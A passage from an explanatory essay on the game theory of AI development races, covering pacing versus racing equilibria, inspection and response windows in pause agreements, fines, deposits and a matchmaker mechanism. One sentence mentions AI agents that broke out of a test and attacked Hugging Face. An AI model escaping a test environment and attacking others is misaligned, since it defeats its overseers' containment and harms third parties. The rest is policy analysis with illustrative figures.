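| **1.2** | 0.313 | 0.400 | 0.333 | Pacing, and no universal racing |

At 0.2, racing beats pacing outright. At 0.8, both companies would rather pace, but a leader facing a rival determined to race still does better by racing (0.357) than by pacing (0.333). At 1.2, the leader does better by pacing, even against that rival.

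If the companies discount profits at 10 percent a year, one unit of time in the model is 30 years, and the cutoffs are hazards of about 1.7 and 3.3 percent a year. Many people who work on AI would put the danger of an all-out race above those levels. But the cutoffs rise with α, so only a much greater danger would hold back a company whose profits respond much more strongly to its own progress.

When the rival's effect, β, is close to α, companies mostly take business from each other and gain little by racing together. The lower cutoff then falls toward zero while the upper one stays the same, so either pacing or racing could sustain itself at quite small hazards.

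Faster safety research also helps. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and a hazard of 0.8 now rules out universal racing. This result assumes that the full hazard appears as soon as the frontier passes the threshold. If the hazard instead starts at zero and grows as the frontier moves further past the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh find that racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the companies can.

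### Where the companies start from

Even if pacing is an equilibrium, the companies may not reach it from where they are now. If they are level with each other but already above the safety threshold, they must stop and wait for safety to catch up, losing growth and living with the hazard in the meantime. By the paper's formulas, at a hazard of 0.8 they will do this only if the wait is under 0.1 units of time, or about three years on the 30-year scale. At a hazard of 1.2, they will wait up to five and a half years. If the wait would be longer than the limit, they race forever, even under the strategies designed for pacing. An agreement signed late, when capability is far ahead of safety, may therefore fail among companies that would have kept the same agreement earlier.

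A large lead can also keep the leader from slowing down. Under the pacing strategies, the company behind races until it catches up, while the leader slows down if it finds this worthwhile. At a hazard of 0.8, a leader at the safety threshold slows down only if its profits are less than about 1.7 times its rival's. With a bigger lead, it would give up too much by waiting. Above the upper cutoff, a leader at the threshold slows down however far ahead it is.

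One of the paper's examples shows what a leader risks by slowing down first. The numbers are the same as above, except that the hazard now grows with distance from safety and has the same effect on racing profits as a constant 0.9. The leader is at the threshold with a small lead. If it races at once, it gets 0.345 per unit of current profit. If it slows down and the rival keeps racing after catching up, it gets 0.340. If the rival paces once they are level, the formula gives 0.370. Slowing down therefore loses the leader 0.005 if it fails and gains it 0.025 if it succeeds, so the leader should try it if it sees at least a 17 percent chance that the rival will follow. By this calculation, Anthropic's voluntary delays look like sensible bets, provided that its rivals are close behind and can see what it is doing.

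### Agreements that remember

Companies that respond only to the present position cannot punish each other for past actions or keep a promise. The paper's second theorem is about what all the subgame-perfect equilibria have in common when strategies can depend on everything that has happened.

When the hazard is below the lower cutoff and r + λ is greater than (α² + β²)/(α − β), the companies race forever in every equilibrium that starts with them level at the safety threshold, so no system of threats and rewards can stop them. The worked case does not meet the second condition, because the right-hand side is 5 and r + λ is 3.2 when the hazard is 0.2. A discount rate of 5 would meet it.

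The extra condition is needed because more patient companies have other ways to cooperate. Fudenberg and Koh show that between the two cutoffs, if r + λ is less than α, both companies can earn more by taking turns, with one racing while the other waits, than by pacing. The threat of permanent racing also enforces this arrangement, but taking turns carries a risk of disaster that pacing would have avoided. A self-enforcing agreement can therefore be an agreement to share the profits of dangerous development.

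The theorem's other half sets an upper bound on the chance of disaster by any given date, in any equilibrium. It applies when r is greater than α and g is greater than 1/2, conditions the worked case narrowly fails to meet. If a company pauses, its rival decides how much danger both will face, and the rival does not want a disaster either. Pausing therefore guarantees a company a minimum payoff, so no equilibrium can be dangerous enough to leave either company with less.

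The paper then returns to the grim trigger, with more general profit functions that can differ between the companies. Suppose the companies start level at the threshold and the hazard never rises above (1 − g)α. Permanent pacing is then a subgame-perfect outcome, enforced by the grim trigger, if and only if each company gets at least as much from pacing as from mutual racing, both now and at every capability level they will pass through. With a constant hazard of 0.8, each company gets 0.4 from pacing and 0.357 from racing, so the agreement holds. The cap on the hazard keeps the threat of permanent racing credible, because above it a leader would rather slow down than race for ever. At a hazard of 1.2, the companies can still use the pacing strategies, which don't depend on that threat.

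This result is demanding because its condition is necessary as well as sufficient. Permanent pacing is impossible if even one company prefers the race, or if racing becomes the better choice at even one future stage of AI. A developer that expected some later model to be worth far more to whoever had it first could not credibly promise to pace for good.

Unlike the grim trigger in Gan's table, this one does not require companies to give the future any minimum weight beyond what the two payoffs already include. Each company sees immediately when its rival speeds up, so a company that breaks the agreement cannot earn 3.2 for a round before its rival responds. Pacing becomes harder to sustain if companies can hide new models before releasing them.

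### A race with a finish line

Fudenberg and Koh's model has no winner, because profits keep growing until a disaster. *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) studies a race that ends with a prize. A safe developer needs W rounds to reach it, and an unsafe one needs only W/s, where s is greater than 1. Developers also earn a smaller benefit in each round, and safe ones pay for their precautions. A developer that is unsafe in every round suffers a disaster with probability pᵣ, and one that is unsafe in half the rounds runs half that risk.

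Some developers in the model are always safe, and some are always unsafe. Others are conditionally safe, which means they play safe in the first round and then copy their opponent's previous move. This is a milder form of reciprocity than the grim trigger, since it forgives an opponent that returns to safety. Developers imitate those who have earned more, with occasional errors and experiments, rather than working out their best strategy in advance. The model tracks which strategies spread.

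In a short race, where the prize far outweighs the benefits along the way, developers do better if they are all safe whenever the disaster risk, pᵣ, is above 1 − 1/s, where s is the speed of unsafe developers relative to safe ones. But safe strategies spread only if pᵣ is above 1 − 1/(3s). When unsafe developers are one and a half times as fast, these thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. At risks between the two, developers learn to be unsafe even though they would all do better being safe. In a simulation, 81 percent of the population ended up always unsafe when the disaster risk was 75 percent, and almost nobody did when it was 90 percent.

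Reciprocity does not change the short-race thresholds, because a conditionally safe developer plays safe in the first round, falls behind, and cannot catch up by copying its opponent afterwards. When the race lasts a million rounds, the prize is small compared with what developers earn along the way. With the same 75 percent risk, always-unsafe developers then made up at most a fifth of the population in the two cases Han and colleagues show. In long races, conditional safety works even when unsafe behaviour is hard to detect.

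Imitation in a population of 100 is a poor description of a few companies whose executives know each other and plan ahead. But the reason reciprocity fails in the short race does not depend on imitation. A threat to respond next round is useless if this round decides the race, and Abraham and colleagues' agreement fails for the same reason when AGI is likely to arrive soon. Whether reciprocity can work therefore depends heavily on how close developers think they are to AGI. Han and colleagues warn that announcing AGI as imminent could speed up the race and reduce precautions. Amodei's case for pacing faces the same difficulty because it relies on evidence that AI has begun to build its successors, which is also evidence that little time remains for reciprocity to work.

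### Newcomers

Fudenberg and Koh's model has two companies and no way for a third to enter. Pacing makes entry easier because the leading companies are holding back. If they develop at half speed, a newcomer outside the agreement that starts one year of full-speed work behind catches up in two years by working at full speed.

The newcomer adds no danger while it is behind, because the hazard depends only on the most advanced developer. Once it catches up, if it has the same payoffs as the others and the hazard is 0.8, it too should prefer 0.4 to 0.357 and join them in holding back. If it gains more from its own progress than they do from theirs, it may race past them. The newcomer then determines the hazard, and the original companies give up profit by holding back without making anyone safer.

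The grim trigger also harms more than the company that breaks the agreement. The others can respond only by racing too, which hurts every company that kept its word and makes a disaster more likely for people outside the agreement. In the short races that Han and colleagues model, adding teams widens the range of risks over which unsafe behaviour prevails, because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one team that ignores safety, and that team wins the prize. A pact among today's leading developers would need either very few capable outsiders or some way for members to restrain them other than by racing themselves.

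### The temptation to forgive

Suppose a breach has triggered the punishment. Both sides now face 1.0 a round forever, but they could get 2.5 by dropping the punishment and going back to pausing, so both have every reason to agree to that. But if both can foresee this reconciliation, they know a breach will go unpunished, and the threat no longer deters one. Subgame-perfect equilibrium does not rule this out. It requires only that neither side can gain by abandoning the punishment alone, so it allows punishments that both would gain by abandoning together.

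Some forgiveness is also useful because, under a grim trigger, one mistake ends the agreement for good. If each party has a 2 percent chance per round of breaching by accident or appearing to breach, a pause between two parties has a 67 percent chance of lasting ten rounds. With six parties, the chance is 30 percent.

Milder punishments can still deter violations. For Gan's payoffs, the table below shows the smallest weight on the next round at which each punishment deters them.

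| Response to a breach | Smallest δ |
|---|---|
| Both race for ever | 0.32 |
| Both race for two rounds, then pause again | 0.35 |
| Both race for one round, then pause again | 0.47 |
| The violator pauses for one round while the other races, then both pause | 0.37 |

The punishment in the last row deals best with the temptation to forgive. The injured party gets 3.2 in the punishment round, so it does not want to skip that round. The violator gets only 0.6 but accepts this to restore the agreement, because refusing would only postpone the punishment. One round of compensation deters violations almost as well as racing forever, and at Gan's risk levels it is less dangerous than both sides racing.

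Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategies include something similar to renegotiation, though their paper does not model renegotiation itself. Whichever company broke the agreement, the one behind races until it is level while the one in front waits, and then both resume pacing. This restores the agreement after a small breach, within the limits on the size of the lead and the distance above safety. After a large breach, the violator would rather keep going than wait, and neither forgiveness nor the threat of a race will bring it back to the agreement.

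### The race remains an equilibrium

Racing in every round is also a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the repeated game, however patient the two sides are. If each side expects the other to race no matter what, neither can gain by pausing. Better enforcement does not remove this possibility. Gan proves that mutual restraint can be an equilibrium of his one-shot game once it includes costly monitoring and a credible response, but he notes that mutual racing remains one too. Fudenberg and Koh's model has the same problem everywhere between the two cutoffs.

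Repetition still matters, because the decision now depends on how likely a side thinks its rival is to cooperate. Suppose the rival will either follow the grim trigger or race for ever. A side that follows the trigger against a racer loses 0.4 in the first round, and from then on both race. Against a rival that cooperates, it gains (2.2δ − 0.7)/(1 − δ) compared with racing from the start. If δ is 0.35, it should cooperate only if it is at least 79 percent sure of the rival. At 0.5, the figure is 33 percent, and at 0.9 it is 3 percent. The more rounds a side expects, the less sure of its rival it needs to be to try the pause.

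This makes a self-enforcing agreement more plausible than the existence of a racing equilibrium alone suggests, but only if developers can tolerate the loss from being wrong for one round. A developer that thinks the next model could decide the race stands to lose far more than 0.4 by pausing at the wrong time, so it will want to be nearly certain before it pauses.

When companies could either pace or race in equilibrium, statements like Altman's and Amodei's can raise each company's expectation that others will pause, which makes pausing worthwhile. Visibly holding back for a round is better evidence than any statement, because with these payoffs a company that does so loses 0.4 if nobody follows.

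## How much monitoring does an agreement need, and how long can it last?

Rivals can respond only to a breach they know about. In the repeated games above, they always find out, but a developer that trains a model in secret might go undetected for months or indefinitely. Even so, a surprisingly low chance of detection can be enough to keep both sides in compliance.

In the payoff table, suppose that one side secretly races and the other discovers this in time with probability q, then goes back to racing. The violator gets 1.0 if caught and 3.2 if not, while complying would have given it 2.5. Cheating does not pay if

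1.0q + 3.2(1 − q) ≤ 2.5

which simplifies to q ≥ 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent. Inspectors who miss two breaches in three are therefore good enough to deter one. But as Gan points out, a side that cheated anyway would still succeed about 68 percent of the time.

A side might cheat anyway because it wants control more than the inspectors think. If it values control at 6 instead of 4, with all else unchanged, it gets 3.4 by complying, 4.8 by racing alone and 1.6 if both sides race. Inspectors then need a 44 percent chance of catching it to deter it. The required chance rises with the value of control, but with these risks and costs it never passes 70 percent. Inspectors who catch seven breaches in ten would therefore deter even a side that cared only about control, as long as getting caught still led to an even race.

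### How long can a model stay hidden?

Cheating also has to be discovered early enough for the discovery to be useful. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh extend their model of two companies to include secret development. Each new AI model stays inside the company for a fixed lag L before release. Until then, the rival can't see it, and it doesn't earn money or add to the danger. A company that starts racing therefore has L units of time before its rival can respond, and it builds a lead of (1 − g)L in that time. The rival can't close this lead because both companies then race at full speed.

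Their Proposition 4 describes when pacing can still be a Nash equilibrium. With a constant hazard, the answer depends on the same two cutoffs as before:

- **Below (1 − g)(α − β):** pacing fails however short the lag is.
- **Between the cutoffs:** pacing works if L is no longer than some limit L*, and fails if it is longer.
- **At or above (1 − g)α:** pacing works at any lag, because racing is too dangerous to be worthwhile even against a rival that never finds out.

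To find L*, compare what a company gets by pacing with what it gets by cheating, if its rival keeps pacing until the lag is over and never slows down again after that. With a constant hazard λ, cheating is worth

B(L) = (1 − e^(−aL))/a + e^(−aL)/b

where a = r − α + βg + λ and b = r − α + β + λ. In the earlier example, α is 2, β is 1, g is 1/2, r is 3 and the hazard is 0.8, so a is 2.3 and b is 2.8. With no lag, cheating gives 1/2.8, or 0.357, the same as mutual racing. As the lag grows, the payoff climbs toward 1/2.3, or 0.435. Pacing gives 0.4, and the two are equal when e^(−2.3L) is 0.448, so L* is about 0.35 units of time. A violator that had this long would build a lead that kept its profits about 19 percent higher than in an even race, until a disaster ended them.

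The limit, L*, rises steeply with the hazard. By the same formula, it is 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6 and 0.61 at a hazard of 0.9, and there is no limit at a hazard of 1.

If one unit of time is 30 years, as it was when the companies discounted profits at 10 percent a year, 0.35 units is more than ten years, and secrecy would hardly matter. But on that scale a company's own full-speed progress raises its profits by only about 7 percent a year, which is very slow for AI. Suppose instead that its own progress raises its profits at a rate of 100 percent a year and its rival's progress lowers them at 95 percent, with the same discount rate and g still at 1/2. L* is then a little under five months at a hazard of 4 percent a year and about 19 months at 10 percent. These figures are also invented, but they show how a few months of secrecy could ruin an agreement in a fast-growing business.

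Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the lag by tracking a company's internal models before release. But they assume that a hidden model is harmless, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had broken out of a test. If hidden models are dangerous from the start, a violator has less reason to race in secret, because it takes on risk before it earns anything. A secret race is also worse for everyone else, who face a danger they don't know about.

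### When faster detection backfires

Monitoring can also reassure a rival that a company has stopped. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study two companies that develop at full speed until they stop for good. Each learns only after a random delay that the other has stopped. During that delay, the company that stopped falls behind, and the danger continues because its rival is still advancing.

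If news travels slowly enough, neither company gains by stopping first. Racing for ever is then an equilibrium, in which disaster is certain in the long run. If news is immediate and the hazard is high enough, the companies always stop early enough that disaster is not certain.

Faster detection removes the endless race but tempts each company to wait for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself. This matters most when each company is moderately confident, but not sure, that its rival is the kind that would ever stop. Fudenberg and Koh find that in this case, speeding up detection can at first make an early stop harder to sustain, because a company loses less by waiting for proof. Speeding it up further makes an early stop possible again, because a company that stops first no longer has to wait long for its rival to follow. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore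 make an early stop less likely, even where a large improvement would help.

### Who would pay for the inspectors?

Monitoring has been free so far. Gan's agreement game gives it a price and asks whether two governments would agree to pay. It covers the decisions at one review date during a pause, in this order:

1. The government whose country leads in AI proposes a level of monitoring, m. This is the rate at which inspectors would discover a secret advance, in findings per month.
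2. The other government accepts or refuses. If it refuses, both race and get 1.0.
3. If it accepts, each pays 27m for the inspections. Both then choose, at the same time, whether to pause or secretly advance.
4. If only one advances, the inspectors may discover it. The discovery helps only if it comes within the **response window**, the time the other side has before its answer would come too late.
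5. After a timely discovery, the side that complied decides whether to restart development. If it restarts, both get the 1.0 of a mutual race. If it waits, or if no discovery comes in time, the violator gets 3.2 and the other side gets 0.6. The cost of inspections comes off every payoff.

The analysis starts with the last decision because the earlier ones depend on it. The side that complied does better by restarting than by waiting, so its threat to restart is credible.

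Next comes the choice to comply. If the window is w months long, inspectors discover a breach in time with probability 1 − e^(−mw). Setting this to at least 32 percent gives the **deterrence bound**:

m ≥ 0.383/w

where 0.383 is the natural logarithm of 2.2/1.5. A window of 12 months requires 0.032 findings per month. At that rate, inspectors would take 31 months on average to discover a breach, but the chance that they do so within the first 12 is enough to deter it.

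Finally, the participation constraint limits what each government will pay for inspections, 27m, to the 1.5 it gains from cooperating. This gives the **participation bound**:

m ≤ 1.5/27, or about 0.056

A shorter window raises the deterrence bound but does not change the participation bound. The two bounds are equal when the window is 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. If the window is shorter, any monitoring strong enough to deter a breach costs more than the agreement is worth.

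The participation bound also limits how safe an agreement can be. Even with a 12-month window, the most monitoring that both governments would pay for gives them about a 49 percent chance of catching a breach in time. Reducing a violator's chance of success to 10 percent would take 0.19 findings per month and cost each side 5.2, more than three times its gain from cooperating. Near certainty would require much cheaper inspections than those in this example.

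### Why time runs out

The response window gets shorter during a pause, even if both sides comply. In Gan's example, a country that starts six months behind would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. It takes that long because about four-fifths of the follower's initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and that contribution shrinks toward zero as the gap closes.

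A mutual pause keeps the gap in capability fixed, but both countries go on adding chips and data centres. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that the speed of research grows with the square root of computing power. After a year of pausing, a secret programme can therefore do research twice as fast as it could have on the first day, so it needs less time to make the same progress.

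| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings per month needed | Payoff after paying for them | Would both accept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 | Yes |
| **6** | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 | Yes |
| **12** | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 | Yes |
| **18** | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 | Yes |
| **24** | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 | No |

The window reaches the critical 6.89 months at month 18.9. Inspectors could still deter a breach after that, but by month 24 paying them would leave each government with a payoff of 0.70, less than the 1.0 it would get from racing.

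An agreement that sets a fixed deadline for detecting breaches will therefore become too lax. A one-year deadline suits the first day of the pause, but a country that begins a secret programme at month 12 will catch up in 8.61 months. Inspectors who discover that programme after ten months will have met the deadline but will be too late.

Gan varies the terms to see how the last workable date moves:

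| Terms | Last date at which both would still accept |
|---|---|
| **Baseline** | Month 18.9 |
| **Restarting takes one month** | Month 14.8 |
| **Restarting takes two months** | Month 10.9 |
| **Computing power doubles every three months** | Month 10.9 |
| **Both countries do the same safety research** | Month 25.5 |
| **Monitoring costs half as much** | Month 31.8 |
| **Monitoring costs twice as much** | Never |

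If monitoring costs twice as much, each government will pay for at most 0.028 findings per month, but deterrence requires 0.032 even on the first day. If it costs half as much, the game stops applying at month 31.8 of the example's 36-month pause, because from then on a violator would not have time to catch up before the pause ended.

A pause is safer if the country behind does as much safety research as the leader. In Gan's simulation, this reduces the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month pause by 32 percent. Applying that reduction to the 10 percent risk in the payoff table lowers it to 6.8 percent and raises the payoff for mutual pausing from 2.5 to about 2.6. Cheating is then less tempting, so a 27 percent chance of discovery deters it, and each government will pay more for inspections. Together these effects shorten the critical window to 5.44 months. The extra safety research must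 be verified too, but it extends the agreement as long as verifying it adds less than 27 percent to the cost of monitoring.

Plan A calls for a five-year pause, from 2035 to 2040. With the baseline numbers, the governments would stop wanting to pay for the necessary inspections with more than three years of the pause left.

The window shrinks only because computing power grows, so one remedy would be to stop adding it. In *Additional research for Plan A* (2026), the AI Futures Project, which wrote Plan A, discusses a related criticism from the researcher Tom Davidson. He objected that the plan accumulates "dry tinder", meaning computing power that developers could quickly use to build more capable AI if regulation broke down. The project is interested in a version that limits computing power instead. But in the discussion under the post, one commenter defends the original design, arguing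 that new algorithms, unlike chips, leak to secret projects.

The disagreement is about which chips a secret programme can use. In Gan's model, the programme benefits from all the growth in its country's computing power. If inspectors can watch the declared data centres well enough, a violator has only the chips it managed to hide. A comment under *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the project's estimate that if China spent the year before a deal diverting chips, it could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. A hidden stock that never grew would not shorten the response window over time, but ideas leaking from legitimate research still might.

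### Rivals that are nearly equal

The baseline example has a clear leader, and the country behind depends mostly on the leader's ideas. A country that does more of its own research catches up faster, because its progress doesn't slow as it gets closer. If ideas from the leader account for 41 percent of its initial progress instead of 81 percent, the response window starts at 7.6 months and the agreement lasts only until month 2.5.

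If a country six months behind the leader has as much computing power and relies entirely on its own research, it catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times the baseline amount of monitoring, which the two governments will not pay for at any date. They would pay if monitoring cost half as much, but the agreement would then last only about five months according to Gan's formula.

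Two countries with equally capable AI have no response window by this definition, since a secret advance puts the violator ahead on the first day. If any lead is decisive, no amount of monitoring can deter a violation. Gan therefore considers how large a lead must be to be decisive, measured in months of full-speed progress from the start of the pause. If six months of progress is enough, an agreement is never possible. If it takes 12 months of progress, an agreement can last until month 12.4, and if it takes 18, until month 22.8. Companies whose best models regularly overtake one another are closer to the case of equal capability than to the baseline, so a pact among them would need particularly cheap and fast monitoring.

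Unequal prospects can also shorten an agreement. If the leader would get 55 percent of control in an open race instead of half, the other country expects less from cooperating, while a successful breach is worth as much to it as before. Deterring that country from breaching takes a 38 percent chance of discovery, and the agreement lasts until month 10.8.

### How much weight can the dates bear?

Month 18.9 depends on illustrative values for the payoffs and the cost of monitoring, and Gan does not offer it as a forecast. Doubling the monitoring cost rules out an agreement altogether. The finding that the window shrinks is less sensitive to the inputs. It holds in every variation he tries that has a window to begin with, but all of them assume that a secret programme can use the growing supply of chips.

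The baseline also assumes that, throughout the pause, there are 12 months to respond to a secret advance by the leader. But the leader's computing power grows too, so there is little reason to expect this window to stay fixed while the other shrinks. If it shrinks in the same way, and 12 months' worth of progress is decisive, the last workable date moves from month 18.9 to month 12.4.

A more basic assumption is that a temporary lead is valuable. In Gan's simulation, a country that secretly advances from the first day overtakes a leader that pauses for all 36 months. But the leader then restarts and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6. If only being first to that milestone counts, the breach achieves nothing. The response window matters only if a country could use its lead to do something decisive before the other side recovered, and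 the model does not specify what that would be.

The payoff table also assumes much milder risks than the simulated scenario, where racing from the start carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. At that level of risk, the countries are playing chicken, so the leader's threat to restart is not credible and no amount of monitoring will deter a violator. After 6.1 months of safety research during the pause, a race is safe enough to make the threat credible, and the agreement can then hold until month 10.4. If racing from the start carries only a 28 percent chance of catastrophe, the threat is credible from the first day, but avoiding the race is worth so little that the governments stop paying for inspections almost at once.

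Finally, Gan assumes that every finding is true and public. A false alarm would restart the race between two countries that had both complied. Inspectors under Plan A would also start from each country's declaration of its own chips, and a country planning a breach has a reason to declare fewer than it owns.

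## Can penalties and payments make compliance and honest reporting pay?

A country that is thinking of cheating will declare its chips honestly only if the rules make honesty the better choice. **Mechanism design** is the branch of economics that looks for such rules. It is nicknamed "reverse game theory" (*Institutional AI*, 2026) because it starts from a desired result and looks for rules that would lead self-interested parties to it, whereas game theory usually starts from the rules and asks what those parties will do.

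The search is easier because of the **revelation principle**. If some set of rules leads self-interested parties to a result, so does a set that asks each party for its private information and makes honesty its best reply. The new rules build in whatever bluffing the parties would have done under the old ones, so nobody gains by bluffing again. To show that no scheme can work, it is therefore enough to rule out those that make honesty each party's best reply. The principle assumes that the designer keeps its word about how it will use the answers. Without that assurance, a developer that admits it would lose little by pausing may fear a longer pause next time.

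An ideal scheme would obtain truthful reports, rely on willing participants and need no outside money, a condition called **budget balance**. These three conditions can conflict. Suppose two developers are considering a mutual pause. Compared with a race, each is equally likely to gain 1.5 or lose 1.0 from the pause, and each knows only its own figure. A pause benefits them jointly unless both would lose, so they agree that a developer reporting a gain will pay x to one reporting a loss.

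A developer that would lose from a pause joins only if the payment x is at least 1.0. A developer that would gain can pretend it would lose. It then collects x if the other developer reports a gain, but there is no pause if the other reports a loss. On average, it gets 1.5 − x/2 by being honest and 0.75 + x/2 by lying, so it is honest only if x is at most 0.75, and no payment can meet both conditions.

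The developers can avoid this problem by giving something up. An outside funder could add 0.5 to a payment of 0.5 from the developer that gains. A law could compel both developers to take part with x set at 0.75, but a developer that dislikes the pause would then lose 0.125 on average. Or they could pause only when both report a gain. They would then need no payments, but they would miss a worthwhile pause half the time.

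*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) considers a regulator that can test models but cannot see whether a provider complies. A provider pays a fee to enter the market and chooses a licence whose payout depends on the test evidence. The rules must keep out providers that break the requirement and offer every compliant provider a licence worth more than the fee. Providers then reveal what they know about their own compliance by entering or staying out.

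### How large must a fine be?

In the payoff table, a side that races while the other pauses gains 0.7. Suppose inspectors catch it with probability 0.32 and the rival does not go back to racing, so the violator keeps its payoff of 3.2 whether or not it is caught. To deter the violation, the fine must be at least 0.7/0.32, or about 2.2. This is the same amount a violator lost in the previous section when its rival restarted the race, so the fine deters equally well without making a disaster more likely.

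The required fine rises quickly as inspections get worse. It rises again if a successful violator may become too powerful for anyone to collect from:

| Chance of discovery | Smallest fine | Smallest fine if half of violators escape collection |
|---|---|---|
| **100%** | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| **50%** | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| **32%** | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| **10%** | 7.0 | 14.0 |

A developer that can pay at most 1.0 is deterred only if inspectors catch at least 70 percent of breaches. If it can pay less than 0.7, even certain discovery is not enough. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when its assets cannot cover what it might owe. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists this among the conditions that weaken liability as a deterrent. It proposes requiring frontier developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a specialised insurer that they own together. Before anything goes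 wrong, an insurer can charge reckless developers more or refuse to cover them. But insurance can also make developers less careful, so the proposal depends on the insurer monitoring them well. Trout works for an AI insurance company, though the company did not fund the research.

False accusations also raise the fine needed to enforce compliance, because they make complying less attractive. If inspectors wrongly accuse a compliant side 5 percent of the time, the fine must rise from 2.2 to about 2.6.

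A lower penalty for confession can give a violator a reason to report honestly. With a fine of 3.0 and a 32 percent chance of discovery, a violator that stays silent has an expected payoff of 2.24. If it can confess and pay a fine of 0.8 instead, its payoff is 2.4, so confessing is better. Complying would have given it 2.5, so the discount does not encourage breaches.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) notes that fines need no outside money, though they reduce profits and might slow the adoption of AI. But its analysis assumes perfect enforcement and sufficiently large fines, both of which are in doubt here.

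A fine also has to apply to the right behaviour. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* examines the White House accord of September 2026, which commits companies to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. In the model, the accord does not slow the race, because each company gains as much as before from going faster. In the baseline scenario, making every company devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 53.6 percent, while a shared limit on research lowers it to 4.1 percent.

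### Collecting before the race is won

If it might be impossible to collect a penalty from the winning developer, the money has to be collected earlier. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* proposes that developers post a deposit before deploying AGI and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. The forfeit has to be triggered before any catastrophe, because afterwards there may be nobody left to pay.

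Suppose that deployment costs 1, the AI has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and each of two developers would lose 10 in a catastrophe. If the winner takes the whole prize, fear of being second makes them deploy once the prize exceeds 1.25. A developer should wait until the prize reaches 3.75, given its own expected losses from a catastrophe. The paper calls the range from 1.25 to 3.75 the "suicide region". A planner who counted both developers' losses would wait until the prize reached 6.25.

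A deposit of 5 raises the value at which developers deploy from 1.25 to 2.5, and a deposit of 20 raises it to the planner's 6.25. To match the planner, the deposit must generally be twice the loss that the catastrophe would cause one developer. The paper concedes that nobody could post this much against global ruin, and describes the rule as more useful for severe but survivable accidents. Its formula is more lenient than its proposal, because developers lose the deposit only when the AI turns out to be unsafe. If they lost it for every uncertified deployment, a deposit of 4 would have the same effect as 20.

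Even a large deposit may fail to deter a developer that expects to dominate everyone else. The paper therefore suggests sharing the prize as well. In the example, giving the runner-up 40 percent would make both developers wait until 6.25. But if the winner is too powerful to fine, it may also be impossible to force it to share.

In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, companies that publish every capability finding immediately share the prize, so none can get ahead. They then slow to the pace they would choose together. In practice, companies publish late and keep some results private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

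### The matchmaker

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) aims to avoid the need for an enforcer by making participation profitable. A matchmaker brokers deals in which two developers share computing power, data or research results that do not conflict commercially. It charges a fee for each deal and spends the money on alignment research, which aims to make AI do what its developers intend. The fee acts as a Pigouvian tax, a charge on an activity for the harm it does to others, because each deal speeds up both developers and leaves less time for safety research.

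Suppose two developers are worth 100 each, and a deal would add 20 to their combined value. Kapelko assumes that arranging such deals directly is too expensive, because the developers must find assets that fit together, settle who owns the results and check each other's compliance. If this costs them 24 in total, each loses 2 by dealing directly. If they instead use the matchmaker and split its fee of 8, each gains 6.

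After one deal, the pair might work together without the matchmaker and save 4 each. Kapelko proposes excluding them from later deals. With one deal per period, a developer that bypasses the matchmaker gains 4 now and loses 6 in every later period, so exclusion deters it if it gives the next period a weight above 0.4. This assumes that an excluded developer gets no more deals of any kind, but two developers that have learned to work together could keep doing so without the matchmaker, unless they soon ran out of useful things to share.

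Kapelko proves that the suicide region closes in finite time if deals continue, the money makes the AI safer, and the runner-up gets some of the prize. With the costs from the deposit example and 10 percent of the prize going to the runner-up, the region closes once the AI is 98.75 percent likely to be safe. When the fund pays for most of the progress, doubling the number of deals shortens the time this takes by only about 29 percent. The developers may enter the region and deploy before it closes, so the scheme has to start early.

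The fund may also pay for alignment research that makes AI more capable. If too much of its work does this, safety can't catch up, however many deals are made. In the stricter version of the model, any such leakage into capability makes a very large number of deals self-defeating. Kapelko proposes that the matchmaker fund only projects that score low on a measure of their link to general capability, but accepts that nobody can reduce the leakage to zero.

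Kapelko says that the gains from cooperation far exceed "any reasonable fee", but does not check whether the correct fee, one that covers the harm from a catastrophe, is reasonable. By the paper's formula, this fee takes the developers' whole gain when a catastrophe costs μ/(λe^(−λτ)) times the value of an average developer. Here μ is the growth rate of that value, λ is the rate of safety learning and τ is the time spent on safety before deployment. With μ at 20 percent a year, λ at 10 percent a year and τ at five years, the limit is about 3.3 times. Above that limit, a fee that covers the harm exceeds the developers' gain and deters them all, while a lower fee subsidises the race.

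The mechanism also doesn't limit how fast developers go. A developer can refuse every deal and race as before, and accepting deals makes it faster. Kapelko acknowledges that government programmes could ignore a voluntary broker, but replies that rival governments would not be cooperating anyway. That may be true, but it means the matchmaker cannot influence those programmes by threatening to withhold future deals.

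### Punishing only those who promised

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2022) adds promises and sanctions to the short race described earlier, in which unsafe developers are faster but may lose everything in a disaster. The table shows each developer's approximate expected prize per round when unsafe developers are one and a half times as fast as safe ones. A safe developer with no rival would earn a payoff of 1.

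| Risk of disaster | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 0.50 | 0.68 | 1.35 |
| **60%** | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| **90%** | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

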